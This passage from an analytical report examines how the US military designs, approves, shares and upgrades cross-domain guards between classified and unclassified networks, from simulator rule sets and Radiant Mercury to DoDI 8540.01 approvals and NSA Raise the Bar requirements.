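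In another example, the classified side sends nine Fire messages. The guard blocks five, passes three unchanged and alters one, so the other side receives four. Engineers can check those totals automatically, but correct totals don't guarantee that the training makes sense. If the guard blocks a Fire message but passes the Detonation that follows, the crew on the other side sees an explosion without the shot that caused it. The team therefore also put maps of the two sides next to each other and looked for differences.

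Removing the obviously secret field is often not enough. A guard could delete an aircraft's top speed from every message, but anyone who receives a series of positions can calculate its speed and acceleration. Some secrets can be inferred only from a large amount of data. Valle and Djahandari (2010), in *Implications of Interoperating with Non-Hierarchical Security Domains*, point out that one shot doesn't reveal a weapon's maximum range, but the logs of hundreds of events might. Their guard's rules can't work statistically, so people have to be ordered to delete the logs or not to analyze them. The guard can't judge conversation either, so pilots get a briefing on what not to say, and experts listen in.

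### From a classification guide to working code

A rule set starts with a security classification guide, the document that lists what is secret about an aircraft. A working group of pilots, simulator builders, guard engineers and security officials goes through the guide and asks which simulator data could reveal each secret.

McElveen and colleagues give the example of a made-up aircraft whose loiter time, how long it can stay in an area, is secret. Fuel data would reveal it, and so would takeoff and landing times. An instructor who resupplies the aircraft mid-exercise might also reveal it. Protecting this one fact therefore requires three rules, one for each type of message.

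The group writes its rules in plain English, and once the approving official agrees, engineers turn them into code. The simulator's manufacturer has to certify how the simulator represents each feature, because a rule that replaces platform A with platform B fails if the simulator encodes either platform differently than the engineers assumed.

Testing has four phases. Engineers first check the equipment in an unclassified laboratory, then run the real rules on recorded traffic in a classified one. In the third phase, two sites train live while both operate at the higher classification level, so a mistake exposes secrets only to people with clearance. The fourth phase uses a site that operates at the lower level. The last two phases each take at least three training events.

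Even with all this testing, the rules depend heavily on judgment. Officials write classification guides mainly for buying and fielding aircraft, and most of their content has nothing to do with simulation. Chapman and Valle, who had helped create nearly a dozen rule sets, write that the working groups have to rely on "informed intuition". Two competent groups could easily write different rules from the same guide.

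Rules can also be too strict. During early tests, operators playing the lower side asked for information that the guard was withholding. Djahandari, Archer and Danner (2009), in *Cross Domain Solution Challenges Transitioning From Concept to Operations*, found that the rules were too broad and that there was no security reason to withhold it. The program caught this because those operators had clearance for the higher side and could discuss what was missing, whereas an ordinary recipient wouldn't know what to ask for.

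### Why the rules keep changing

A new type of aircraft has its own classification guide and simulator, so it needs its own analysis, code and tests. It may also need a different guard. When a more complex simulator joined the network, the program concluded that its first guard design couldn't fully support the simulator without harming training. The program switched to guard software that another government organization had already authorized. The UCDMO wanted this kind of reuse, but the program still had to write its own rules.

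An exercise between two domains that already have an approved rule set needs briefings and a suitable scenario, but usually no new code. A new pairing of domains needs new rules, because the guard must be configured for what the new partner may see. The program had three rule sets at five sites by early 2009 and about a dozen by 2012. It could reuse its equipment authorization at more sites, but each rule set needed its own approval.

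Existing rules also go out of date. *Cross Domain Solution Configuration Management in the Simulation Training Environment* (Danner, Multeri and Morton, 2010) lists three causes: changes to the classification guide, to the simulator, and to the guard or its rules. A review board sorts each change into one of four levels. The most serious changes require the whole system to be authorized again, and only the least serious need no testing.

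Once a site installs a change from the top three levels, it can't use the new software in cross-domain training until the tests and paperwork are done. Until then, it can keep a set of drives with the old software or pause that training. Simulators of the same aircraft get updates at different times, so the program may have to keep the old version approved at one base while testing the new one at another. The board received more requests than expected. Some members couldn't read the classified descriptions of the changes they were supposed to judge because they lacked access to the right network.

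### Running scattered guards from Orlando

The program ran every guard from its operations center in Orlando, Florida, rather than at each base. A cross-domain event takes at least two trained operators in separate roles, so running guards locally at the eight sites approved by January 2010 would have required at least 16 operators, before allowing for leave and turnover.

The security manual that applied to the program stated, "Remote administration of the Controlled Interface is discouraged." Approving officials worried that a management connection would give attackers another way into the guard. Danner (2011), in *Distributed Mission Operations Cross Domain Solution Remote Management in Practice*, describes how the program addressed their concerns. Management traffic runs on an encrypted network separate from the simulation traffic. Operators in Orlando log in under limited roles, and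 only specifically authorized users can install a rule set. Someone at the base switches the equipment on but has no permission to log in, and the system monitors login attempts.

The manual did allow remote administration with strong authentication, a protected connection and written approval, which the approving official gave. Danner counts 18 site authorizations over five years, with two more pending and two in testing. These may cover fewer than 18 bases, because some sites had approvals for two rule sets.

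Danner argues that remote management greatly reduces the number of people who need training, but gives no figure for staff or money saved. The time savings in the paper come mostly from better record-keeping. In the first version of the system, a mismatch between two message counts could take tens of hours to resolve. The third version recorded every message itself, so staff also no longer had to collect separate logs after an event, which could save up to an hour and a half. A guard run by the base could have been improved in the same way. The staffing argument is still convincing, because a small team in Orlando can serve many bases that don't all train at once.

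Central management let the same people install and monitor every rule set, but it did not merge the rules. Each domain's secrets still needed separate analysis and testing.

### Radiant Mercury: one Navy guard in many programs

Many programs use the same Navy product, Radiant Mercury, which Lockheed Martin developed in 1992 and the UCDMO put on its 2007 baseline list. *Tactical Command System*, a Navy budget document for fiscal 2013, describes it as an automated way to remove secrets from formatted data, lower the data's classification and translate it between formats. Nonstandard messages need a human reviewer.

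The guard's central component is a parser that splits each message into fields and builds a new message for release. It needs a definition of every format it handles. *A Survey of Cross Domain Solutions for Distributed Mission Training* (Ross, Oliver and Ryan, 2020) explains that the parser can directly read the type of message the Air Force simulators use. Another simulation standard, High Level Architecture, is harder to handle because exercises can define their own objects. One setup that only passed data upward had to cover more than 300 kinds of object and 800 kinds of interaction, which required over 26,000 parser definitions.

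Installations differ in the networks they join and the data they carry. At a test range in Nevada, Radiant Mercury filters traffic in both directions between a Secret air-defense simulation and unclassified systems. In a 2003 exercise, it passed structured messages between a US-only Secret network and one shared with Australia and other allies, while chat and email went by other means. A simulation center in South Korea uses a translator to convert traffic before it reaches the guard.

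Public documents don't make clear who writes the rules at each installation. Host units set the criteria for ISSE, and the Navy may do something similar. Approval is better documented. *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (Mannix, 2020), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, explains that joint boards, as well as the authorizing official, review a guard before it connects to an ordinary Secret or Top Secret network.

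Most published installation counts come from the manufacturer. Lockheed Martin (2009) announced a Navy contract to support 483 Radiant Mercury systems worldwide. In a later release, Lockheed Martin (2010) claimed "more than 400 sites", including those of foreign partners. C4ISRNET's *Lockheed Martin wins Navy intel contract* (2015) repeats that figure in a quotation from another company release, so the figure may have been out of date by then.

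The closest thing to an official figure is more than 800 installations worldwide, which Ross and colleagues take from a 2018 list by the Navy command responsible for the guard. If that list and the 2009 contract counted the same thing, the number of systems rose by about two thirds in nine years, while Pentagon policy was encouraging shared services. The 2018 figure is unrelated to the 800 items of 2006. Together with BAE Systems' claim for its XTS Guard, it makes a military total above 1,000 guards more likely, though both figures include foreign customers.

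### One track report, two rule sets

Two hypothetical Navy sites, North and South, each have a guard that sends ship tracks from a Secret network to the same coalition network. Several sensors cover the area, including a coastal radar that the partners know about but whose accuracy is secret. North's rules hide which sensor made each report, while South's rules name the sensor but round the position to the nearest ten nautical miles. Both sites receive the same report about a merchant ship.

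| Field | On the Secret network | Released by North | Released by South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track number | 4471 | 4471 | 4471 |
| Time | 09:15 | 09:15 | 09:15 |
| Miles east of port | 62.4 | 62.4 | 60 |
| Miles north of port | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30 |
| Sensor | Coastal radar | Removed | Coastal radar |

Either rule set would protect the secret if both sites used it. But a person on the coalition network can match the two sites' reports by track number and time to get both the radar's name and the exact position it reported. Merchant ships broadcast their own positions, so that person can also work out how far off the radar was. A few hundred reports would give a good estimate of its accuracy.

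Besides giving away the secret, the two sites deprive the partners of useful data. A helicopter crew that gets only South's version has to search a box of 100 square nautical miles for a ship that the Navy has located to a tenth of a mile. A crew that gets only North's version can't tell whether the track came from a good radar or a poor one.

Chapman and Valle describe a real form of this loss. In their example, red sites may see only type C information, green sites may see A and C, and yellow sites may see A, B and C. When all three train together, the green and yellow guards each cut their traffic down to C so that the red sites can receive it. The yellow crews then miss the type A information from green, even though they are cleared to see it and both guards are working correctly.

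There is less public evidence of leaks. Valle and Djahandari write that many training events contain anomalies that could let someone infer a secret. They think people are very unlikely to notice one during the event, but more likely to find one by analyzing the logs.

It is hard to find out how often two rule sets conflict. Chapman and Valle don't report how often their rule sets treated the same data differently. Ross and colleagues reviewed 97 public papers, patents and other documents on guards for simulators, and they don't report a measurement either. Rules usually have the same classification as the domain they protect, so outsiders can't compare them, and an auditor who did might be unable to publish the result.

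Program managers can reply, mostly correctly, that different missions need different rules. A rule that hides one aircraft's loiter time would needlessly remove data about another whose loiter time is public. Applying the strictest rules everywhere would push crews back to training at the lowest common level, as they often do in large exercises anyway.

But that reply only justifies differences that come from the data, the recipients or the purpose. North and South had the same data and recipients, and no difference in purpose explains why their rules differed. Some of the variety is also probably unnecessary, since Valle and Djahandari noticed the same few patterns recurring across rule sets.

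The simulator program's paperwork links every rule to the secret it protects, so a reviewer could compare two rule sets and ask for the reason behind each difference. The reviewer would need clearance for both domains and the cooperation of both owners. Such a review is manageable inside one Air Force program, where the same office approves all the rule sets, but much harder between an Air Force program and a Navy command.

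Mannix examines the more radical option of replacing the Navy's separate networks, and the guards between them, with a true multilevel system. Fewer boundaries would then need their own rules. But Windows and Microsoft Office don't enforce the labels such a system relies on, so the Navy would have to pay for custom applications and retest the system after changes. Simple labels also wouldn't have helped North and South, because neither the radar's name nor the ship's position was secret by itself.

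## What it takes to approve one more guard

A separate guard also needs its own approval. DoDI 8540.01 divides the approval work among the program requesting the guard, its military service, two boards and a risk committee. DISA's connection guide adds the forms, meetings and deadlines.

For each guard, the authorizing official for the guard's own network must accept the risk to that network, and a department-level body must accept the risk to everyone else. The second decision reflects the argument in Paige's 1997 memo that a link to the Secret network is never a purely local matter.

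### From a request to a working guard

Suppose the supply command from the trucking example wants its own guard for pickup messages. Before committing to buy anything, it must contact its service's cross domain support element, the office that handles cross-domain requests. The office needs to know what data will cross, between which networks, and how much the mission would suffer without the link. A colonel or equivalent civilian who can release the money signs a memo confirming the need. The office can still conclude that the command doesn't need a CDS, perhaps because the pickup times are already available on an unclassified system.

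If the need is real, the office asks central providers such as DISA whether they could carry the messages. The command and the office then compare the alternatives, which the department numbers as follows:

1. Use an enterprise service.
2. Use an existing enterprise-hosted CDS, adding a flow or a device if necessary.
3. Share a guard that another organization already runs.
4. Buy a product on the baseline list and use it as tested.
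5. Modify a product on the baseline list.
6. Develop a new product.
7. Use a product that is on the sunset list or missing from the baseline list.

The command must take option 1 or 2 if either meets the need, and nobody may develop a new product unless options 1 through 5 all fall short. From option 4 onward, the command owns the guard and has to get it approved, maintain it and monitor it.

The comparison goes to the Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board, which recommends an option or advises against any CDS. The Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group then chooses. Both bodies meet once a month, and the service's office must submit a request at least 14 days before the technical board's meeting. Members can vote electronically on uncontroversial cases.

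If the working group picks option 4, the command designs the installation, writes a security plan and prepares the tests for its site. The technical board rates the risk, using estimates from several agencies. The service's office usually rates the sensitivity of the data and most of the risk of attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses the type of partner at the other end, here a trucking company, and DISA assesses the threat that comes with the network connection.

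If the working group accepts the rating, it lets the command connect the guard for an on-site assessment, normally for two weeks within a 90-day window. Assessors check the guard's configuration and the network around it. If the department already uses the technology, the working group can approve testing and operation together, so the guard can start operating once the service's office has checked the results and DISA has issued the authorization letter. A technology new to the department goes back to both boards for a third round.

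The riskiest cases go to the department's Information Security Risk Management Committee. In April 2018 the committee delegated many other cases to the working group, including those involving guards whose risk falls within the range expected for their technology, data and mission.

Even if the command passed every test and never missed a meeting, the scheduled steps alone would take about ten weeks: two weeks' notice for the first board meeting, a month until the next one, two weeks' notice of the site assessment and two weeks of testing. Electronic votes could shorten this, but the estimate excludes engineering and paperwork. No public figures show how long approvals take today, so outsiders can't tell how much the Pentagon has improved on the one to two years that programs waited before 2008.

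The boards can approve a guard for up to three years, but DISA's letters normally last no more than one. They never outlast the network's connection approval. Each year the command must therefore test the guard, confirm that its configuration hasn't changed, and show that the mission still needs it and that no enterprise service could replace it. Inspectors visit during the first year and at least every three years after that.

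If the trucking company later needs a sixth field, the command has to register the change and repeat the risk rating and board decisions. Software patches go through the same process unless the technical board has accepted them as minor, so an important security fix could have to wait for a board's decision.

### What a second site can reuse

If a second supply command wants an identical guard, officials accept evidence from earlier tests instead of repeating them, a practice called reciprocity. The first command's security plan, installation procedures and test results count as evidence.

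| Work | What the second command does |
|---|---|
| Laboratory assessment of the product | Reuses it if the filters and security configuration are the same |
| Penetration test that the NSA conducts or oversees | Reuses it for the same version |
| Security plan and test procedures | Adapts the first command's documents |
| Statement of need and search for an enterprise service | Repeats both |
| Network diagram and risk rating | Repeats both for its own network |
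| On-site assessment | Repeats the tests that depend on the site |
| Authorization to operate and department-level authorization | Obtains its own |
| Annual self-assessment and periodic inspections | Repeats them for as long as the guard runs |

Under reciprocity, one laboratory assessment can serve every buyer of a product. But a new filter, or a significant change to the security configuration, requires more laboratory testing of whatever the change affects. Programs with unusual data are the most likely to need new filters, so they benefit least from reciprocity.

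Much of the repeated work is worthwhile. A well-tested guard can still sit on a badly run network, or release the wrong fields because someone misconfigured it, and only a check at the site is likely to find either problem. Repeating the search for an enterprise service is harder to defend. The second command has to ask DISA whether it can carry a certain message even if DISA has just told the first command that it can't.

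Intelligence agencies have a different kind of reciprocity. When an agency connects its own guard to SIPRNet, it registers the guard with DISA and supplies its own authorization and test results. The working group's chair can then have DISA issue the letter without sending the guard through the boards again. This avoids a second approval for that guard, but it doesn't help another site that wants to copy it.

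Joining an existing central service can shorten approval further. In June 2019 the risk committee approved a shorter process for adding customers. Once the boards have approved a provider's filter for this process, the provider can add another customer's flow to the same guard without a new risk review. The flow must connect the same pair of networks, carry the same type of data, use the same version of the filter and pose no greater risk. The working group still has to approve the customer's need. A customer that wants a different filter must go through the full review.

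Sharing a machine therefore saves much less approval work when the customers use different rules. Under the 2019 process, ten units with ten different filters could still need ten risk reviews.

### Lists, letters and limits on copies

A product must pass testing and have long-term support to join the baseline list, and its sponsor must state in writing that the money for that support is available. Officials move a product to the sunset list when its parts are no longer supported, a newer version replaces it, nobody needs what it does, or it has serious security problems.

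A program that wants to use a sunset or unlisted product needs a letter of exception from its component's chief information officer. The letter must justify the choice, compare the alternatives and include any available test results. The program also has to submit a dated plan for moving to a listed product. For a product on the sunset list, both documents are normally due at least a year before the sunset date. The coordinating office reports on all these plans every quarter.

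DoDI 8540.01 doesn't set a maximum length for an exception. The authorizing official and the risk committee agree on a replacement date case by case. The committee has let the working group handle annual reviews of sunset products whose continued use the committee has already approved, as long as the risk rating stays the same. This suggests that owners don't always replace their guards on time.

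The working group can grant a repeatable authorization, which covers many identical copies of a guard up to a maximum number it sets. The owner must prove that the copies match, using site assessments, master configuration disks and disk cloning. Every month, or whenever something changes, the owner reports each copy's serial number, location, deployment dates and local contact. To run more copies, the owner must justify them to the working group.

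The owner also needs a "proliferation control plan". DoDI 8540.01 doesn't define the term, but it presumably means a plan to keep copies of the guard from spreading beyond the approved mission and number.

These rules limit the types of guard and the number of copies under one authorization, but a service may still have as many guards as it can justify. The department does require DISA to keep an inventory of every CDS in operation or awaiting approval, except those on the most restricted intelligence networks.

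### The 2018 suspension and its exemptions

On October 10, 2018, the Pentagon's chief information officer and its under secretary for acquisition suspended the purchase and installation of new point-to-point guards. They required components to use enterprise services as much as possible. They also outlined an exemption process, and DISA added a detailed version of it to its connection guide in May 2021.

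Under this procedure, the supply command fills in a questionnaire about its need for the guard, and a colonel-level official signs it. The service's cross-domain office checks whether the guard is tactical, meaning it works in a combat vehicle, an aircraft or similarly harsh conditions. A tactical guard can go to the technical board without a provider's review, though it may need a plan with dates for meeting any tactical criteria it doesn't yet satisfy. For any other guard, the office asks the appropriate central providers whether they can meet the need.

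If a provider can serve the command, and the command agrees, the command becomes that provider's customer. If no provider can, the command may seek approval for its own guard without an exemption, as long as it meets the criteria for a point-to-point device or has an acceptable plan for meeting them. It generally needs an exemption if it turns down a capable provider or can't meet those criteria on schedule. The NCDSMO decides whether an exemption memo is necessary.

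The program manager signs the memo first. The service's office and the NCDSMO add signed recommendations, and a general, admiral or senior civilian signs for the component. The request then goes to the technical board, the working group and the risk committee. The command must also submit a plan for moving to the provider, or justify to the risk committee its decision not to move.

All this gives a program good reason to accept a provider's offer. Before 2006, programs often had no such offer.

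But the suspension leaves out a large part of the fleet. Most access solutions, which account for the largest number of units, don't need an exemption. Neither do devices with minimal impact on the wider network, such as those that connect completely isolated networks or bring in time and satellite positioning signals. These devices also usually skip the detailed risk review, and DISA can authorize them for three years at a time.

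DISA's guide isn't entirely clear about who decides on tactical guards. Under one passage, the risk committee decides only on guards that need exemptions, which excludes tactical ones. Under another, every new point-to-point request must go to the committee, except those for access and minimal-impact devices. A program manager planning a guard for a new vehicle would need to ask which passage applies.

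The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many exemptions programs have requested or received. The suspension may have stopped hundreds of new guards, or officials may have approved nearly every request.

### How the Army applies the rules

The *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) adds requirements for Secret and unclassified networks. Units can't buy a CDS until they have department-level approval. A unit that needs a point-to-point guard may seek an exemption through the Army's chief information security officer, but only for a product on the baseline list. Seeking the exemption probably adds a step within the Army rather than replacing the Pentagon's review, since the policy also requires approval from the working group and the risk committee.

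The Army also requires each CDS to have its own authorization to operate, with its own record. DoDI 8540.01, by contrast, lets an official authorize a guard either separately or as part of the network it sits on. The official responsible for the network must also give an Army guard separate permission to connect. The extra paperwork makes it harder to overlook a guard when approving a larger system. The Army may have wanted that, because it describes past cross-domain solutions as deficient in their development, deployment and use.

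Guards built into a platform such as the Abrams tank are an exception. The Army keeps one authorization record for each type of platform, with a note of the number in use. The policy's sample note reads "1480 currently operating", though that number may be only an illustration. Someone counting Army authorizations could still mistake more than a thousand devices for one.

As far as public documents show, the basic rules hadn't changed by late 2026. The U.S. Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, still listed DoDI 8540.01 in its online policy library in July 2026. The instruction's 2017 revision was only administrative, so the text still uses the NCDSMO's old name, the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office. The details of the exemption review could have changed less visibly, because DISA's guide summarizes separate NCDSMO guidance, which takes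 precedence over the guide if officials update it.

### Interim approval in 24 to 48 hours

A program with an urgent, mission-critical need can start using a CDS before the normal reviews. It contacts its representative on the working group, who checks the evidence and takes the case to the group's chair. The chair consults the cross-domain offices of the affected components. If the connection is high-risk, the chair also consults the risk committee or the senior official for that mission area. If nobody objects, the chair can approve interim use, within 24 to 48 hours when necessary.

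The other members of the working group learn of the approval afterward. The program's cross-domain office must then quickly bring them the full request, so the program still has to do most of the usual work.

DoDI 8540.01 sets no fixed expiry date for interim approvals, which only have to last long enough to get the request into the normal process. A firm deadline, such as 90 days, would be safer because the working group will find it harder to refuse a link that a unit already depends on. No public record shows how many interim approvals the chair has granted or how many became permanent.

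An urgent route for approving guards is still necessary, because a commander who has to warn an ally tonight can't wait for a monthly meeting. Without a quick approval, the staff would probably use a disc, since approving a disc transfer takes far less effort than approving a guard. The component's own authorizing official can approve disc transfers, or appoint a colonel-level official to do it, without going to a department-level board. The component must still have a written program for these transfers, track the discs and limit the job to designated people.

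### Twenty unique guards and twenty identical ones

Here is an invented example of how much approval work standardization can save. A service wants 20 guards at 20 sites. A full laboratory assessment and penetration test of a new design takes 200 staff-days, and testing a new filter on an existing design takes 40. Each request takes 30 staff-days of paperwork and board reviews, and each on-site assessment takes 15.

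| Fleet | Laboratory tests | Requests and reviews | Site assessments | Total staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new designs | 4,000 | 600 | 300 | 4,900 |
| One new design with 20 different filters | 960 | 600 | 300 | 1,860 |
| 20 identical guards with separate requests | 200 | 600 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 20 identical guards under one repeatable authorization | 200 | 30 | 300 | 530 |

The 20 unique guards take more than nine times as much work as the 20 identical ones under a single authorization. Most of the difference is laboratory work. A common design eliminates 3,040 of the 4,900 staff-days, even with different filters and rules at each site.

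But the first row assumes that nobody has tested any of the 20 designs. If all of them were already on the baseline list and needed no new filters, the service would need only 900 staff-days to approve them. Approving 20 identical guards through separate requests would also take 900 if their design was on the list. Identical guards would then save approval work only if they qualified for a repeatable authorization, which would cut the total to 330 staff-days.

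Many guards can't qualify for a repeatable authorization, because the copies must match in mission and data flows as well as hardware. The Air Force's flight simulator program, with its dozen or so rule sets, couldn't have put all its guards under one such authorization.

Annual reviews can eventually take more staff time than the original approvals. If each review takes ten staff-days, the 20 identical guards with separate requests need 200 staff-days a year. After six years, reviews would have taken 1,200 staff-days, compared with 1,100 for the original approvals. Moving the flows to a central service could reduce this work, but each customer would still have to confirm its need every year.

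### Citadel: a shared service and another route

DISA's new transfer path in Citadel is a useful test of what counts as sharing. Citadel's users build software in separate unclassified and classified environments. Mohseni describes the link between them as an Amazon Web Services product that DISA has integrated into Citadel. DISA offers its development tools to large programs and to small teams with a single application.

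I would call it a shared service, because DISA runs it for many users. It seems closest to the enterprise services for a single community, which DISA's guide calls mission-specific. Mohseni doesn't use that label or give the number of customers.

Citadel is also one more route between unclassified and classified systems. Whether it reduces the total number of routes depends on what its users would have done without it. If ten teams had been about to buy their own guards, Citadel would replace ten routes with one. If they would have burned CDs, it would add an electronic route and reduce the use of discs. Mohseni mentions only the CDs, so this second case seems more likely. That could still be an improvement, since an automated route can inspect and log every transfer.

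The approval work depends on the filters. If Citadel's users all send the same types of files under the same rules, DISA may be able to add new customers through the shorter 2019 process. If each team needs its own filter, the teams would share Amazon's product and DISA's staff but still need separate risk reviews.

An Army team that wanted to use Citadel's transfer path would probably also need a waiver, because the Department of the Army's 2025 cloud policy makes the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency the team's only provider. The Army grants a waiver only if the agency can't meet the need. A team that used an unapproved alternative could immediately lose its network's authorization to operate. The agency is also the only Army organization that may use reciprocity for these services, so the team couldn't simply rely on DISA's test results.

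DISA and the Army are each centralizing, but on different services. Two cloud services are much easier to oversee than dozens of separate guards. But if the Navy and the Air Force followed the Army's example, the Pentagon would have at least four central services doing much the same job, each with its own approvals.

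## Replacing fielded guards when the NSA raises its requirements

A fully approved guard can still fall out of compliance because the NSA keeps tightening its requirements under a strategy called Raise the Bar. The strategy covers how developers design, build and test CDSs and how agencies install and use them. Raise the Bar applies to every CDS that protects US classified information and every CDS sold for export, according to *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the web page of the NSA office that runs the strategy.

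According to Adam, the office updates the requirements every year to deal with new threats, new technology and newly discovered weaknesses. A guard can therefore stop meeting the requirements even if its owner changes nothing.

### When it started and what it requires

The NSA's public page gives no start date for Raise the Bar, and two vendors give different ones. Mercury, which sells cross-domain products, dates the initiative to 2016 and says the NSA later made it stricter. Green Hills Software, whose operating system runs inside some guards, says the NSA first published the standards in 2018. Both could be right if the strategy came two years before the written requirements. BAE Systems called the requirements "recently released" in an August 2019 announcement carried by ASDNews, *BAE raises the bar for multi-domain cybersecurity* (2019), which is consistent with publication in 2018.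 The 2016 date comes from one vendor and would make the strategy older than the NCDSMO, which began operating in 2017.

Outsiders can't read the detailed requirements, because the NSA keeps them on Intelink, a restricted government network. Engineers often summarize the main design principles as RAIN: a guard's filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent of each other and non-bypassable.

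In an older design, the guard that sends pickup messages to the trucking company might use a single program to check the format, the values and any hidden content. An attacker who found a bug in that program could write a message that took control of it, and then send out anything. Under RAIN, a second filter, written separately, checks the message again and is unlikely to have the same bug. The designer also arranges the hardware, for instance with a one-way link between the filters, so that the only physical path to the unclassified network runs through both. An attacker who controls the first filter therefore can't go around the second.

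BAE's announcement mentions requirements for filtering, sanitizing and decomposing data. Decomposing a report means separating its text, pictures and embedded files so that the guard can check each one. AFRL says the NSA accepts a limited number of design patterns, including that of AFRL's X-ARBITOR guard. Guards in vehicles, aircraft and satellites also need active protection against tampering and against stray signals that could reveal data.

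A patch isn't always enough to meet requirements like these. If a guard runs all its filters in one program on one processor, separating them may require a new machine and largely new software.

### What the laboratory does

A new or changed CDS has to go through a laboratory assessment, and Adam describes three main types. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. A delta assessment covers everything changed since the last test. A regression assessment checks fixes to problems found in a full or delta assessment. The NCDSMO also has separate tests for individual filter components and for rule sets.

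Much of the work comes before the testing. Officials settle the scope, length and funding, review the developer's documents, and write an assessment plan. Laboratory staff visit the developer. The laboratory then receives the CDS, installs it and trains its testers to use it. After the tests, officials brief the vendor on the results and hold a wider review of the design's security. The NCDSMO also has rules for the networks on which developers build and test a CDS, so a small company may have to rebuild those networks before it can submit a product.

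X-ARBITOR's laboratory assessment took months, according to AFRL, even though its developers had more than 25 years of experience supporting the ISSE guard. A program with one unusual guard and no such experience would probably take longer.

Testing features that a customer doesn't need makes sense for a product on the baseline list, since the next customer may switch them on. Some of that testing is wasted on a guard that only one program will ever use.

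### One standard, many upgrade projects

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022), President Biden gave the NSA 60 days to order every agency with a CDS connected to a national security system to report on it. Each agency had to do four things:

- confirm that it was collecting and keeping usable logs from its CDSs and the systems connected to them
- confirm that each CDS had the latest authorized patches
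- report how far it had got in upgrading to versions that comply with Raise the Bar
- submit plans, with milestones, for bringing every installation up to the NCDSMO's requirements, including any lack of money that might prevent it

Biden also gave agencies 90 days to set up an inventory of their CDS deployments. Agency heads could exempt certain systems, such as those supporting military activities, if compliance wasn't practicable. They then had to explain to the NSA why they accepted the extra risk, how a break-in would probably affect the mission, and what they were doing to reduce that risk.

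As with the original approvals, the cost of complying depends heavily on how many designs the agencies own. Suppose, with invented figures, that redesigning and testing a guard costs $3 million and installing the new version costs $50,000 per site. Fifty programs with one site each would spend a total of $152.5 million if each had its own design, but $5.5 million if they all used the same one. With fifty designs, the programs would also compete for time in the same certified laboratories.

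The real gap is probably smaller, because a program can replace its own guard with one bought from the baseline list. Adam says that buying a listed product is usually the cheapest and quickest choice, and that modifying one is generally better than starting again. Building a new CDS takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. But a program that switches still has to rewrite its rules for the new guard and connect its systems to it.

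Some programs have needs that listed products may not meet. Bachicha led work on cross-domain transfers at Sandia, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He told a conference of the national laboratories' IT staff that the laboratories' problems differ from those of the typical CDS customer (*Birds of a Feather*, 2022).

An owner can also lose its supplier. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells guards and data diodes, predicted in *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* that the requirements would improve security, affect cost, performance and operating procedures, and drive some vendors out of the market. Owl stands to gain when rivals leave, but its prediction is plausible because a company that has sold only a handful of guards may never recover the cost of a redesign. If that company left the market, its customers would have working guards that nobody was willing to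 upgrade.

### The Coast Guard's shipboard terminal

In May 2023 the Coast Guard, a military service within the Department of Homeland Security, sought a contractor to bring one piece of shipboard equipment, the L3Harris Common End User Terminal, up to the NSA's Raise the Bar requirements. The upgrade also had to cover the terminal's MarCom software, which shares its name with L3Harris's shipboard voice system. When ordering a communication system for its new polar icebreakers, the U.S. Coast Guard (2020) described terminals of this kind as part of that system, along with classified and unclassified switching. The system connects the ship's radios, modems and encryption equipment.

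The original notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *NSA Cybersecurity Directorate "Raise the Bar" 4.0 Requirements guidance* (2023), was a market survey with no contract attached. Companies had 15 days to reply. The Coast Guard listed six steps as the minimum:

1. Fill out the NSA's Raise the Bar forms.
2. Explain the terminal's architecture and design in technical meetings with the Coast Guard and the NSA.
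3. Arrange an independent laboratory assessment of the hardware and software.
4. Change the hardware and software if they don't comply.
5. Go through a second round of laboratory testing if necessary.
6. Correct the forms and resubmit them for approval.

The Coast Guard warned that every step had "schedule and cost implications" but gave no dates or amounts. Steps 4 and 5 would have been hard to estimate because they depend on what the laboratory finds in step 3. If the laboratory found nothing serious in its first assessment, the project would be mostly paperwork and testing and might take under a year. If it found a flaw in the hardware, L3Harris might have to redesign the terminal, wait for another laboratory slot and then replace units on ships that are often at sea, which might take several years. These estimates are based on the months X-ARBITOR spent in testing and Adam's two to five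 years for a new CDS.

The search was also less open than it looked. Six weeks earlier, the Coast Guard had given L3Harris a five-year contract, without competition, to maintain the company's equipment on Coast Guard ships and other assets. L3Harris owns the proprietary rights, according to the justification in SAM Daily's *L3HARRIS Proprietary Systems/Equipment onboard C4ISR Assets* (2023). Another company could have filled out the forms and booked the laboratory, but it would have needed L3Harris's help to explain the design, and even more help to change it.

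The Coast Guard asked for compliance with version 4.0 of the requirements, but the NCDSMO's version 4.1 is dated July 2022, ten months before the notice. The difference between the two may be small. With annual updates, though, a three-year project will probably finish under different requirements from those it started with.

No public contract award appears to name this upgrade. The closest match is a contract the Navy awarded to L3 Technologies in September 2024, again without competition, to upgrade and sustain the company's communication systems on Coast Guard platforms. Defense Daily reported its value as $37.9 million, or just under $50 million with an optional extension. The title of the solicitation, which HigherGov lists under *N6523624D1014*, names four classes of cutter and a training center. It includes upgrades to Symphony, the communications manager that L3Harris sells alongside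 MarCom. None of the public descriptions mention Raise the Bar. The Navy may have included the terminal's upgrade in this contract, or the Coast Guard may have ordered it under the earlier one, postponed it or obtained an exemption.

### What one guard needs to keep running

Raise the Bar adds to the work that a guard's owner already has to do. Adam warns agencies that they can't install a CDS and forget about it.

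| Task | What the owner has to do | Whom the owner depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | Install authorized updates for as long as the guard is in service | The vendor, which supplies all of them |
| Filters and rules | Update checks for malicious code, and revise rules when data formats change | The vendor for filters, the program's engineers for rules |
| Administrators | Train enough specialists to cover leave and turnover | Skilled staff or contractors |
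| Spares and replacements | Keep spare parts, and replace hardware and operating systems before support ends | Manufacturers that may drop the product |
| Monitoring | Collect logs and defend the guard against attack | A cyber defense team |
| Reassessment | Renew the authorization each year, and retest after significant changes | Laboratories, assessors and review boards |

These tasks trigger one another. When a manufacturer stops supporting an operating system, the guard's vendor has to move its software to another one. The new version needs laboratory testing, and then every owner has to install it, check it on site and train administrators. The guard's users may notice no difference, because the same messages cross under the same rules. Adam suggests that many weapon systems could substantially reduce these costs by putting the CDS's functions into hardware such as programmable chips.

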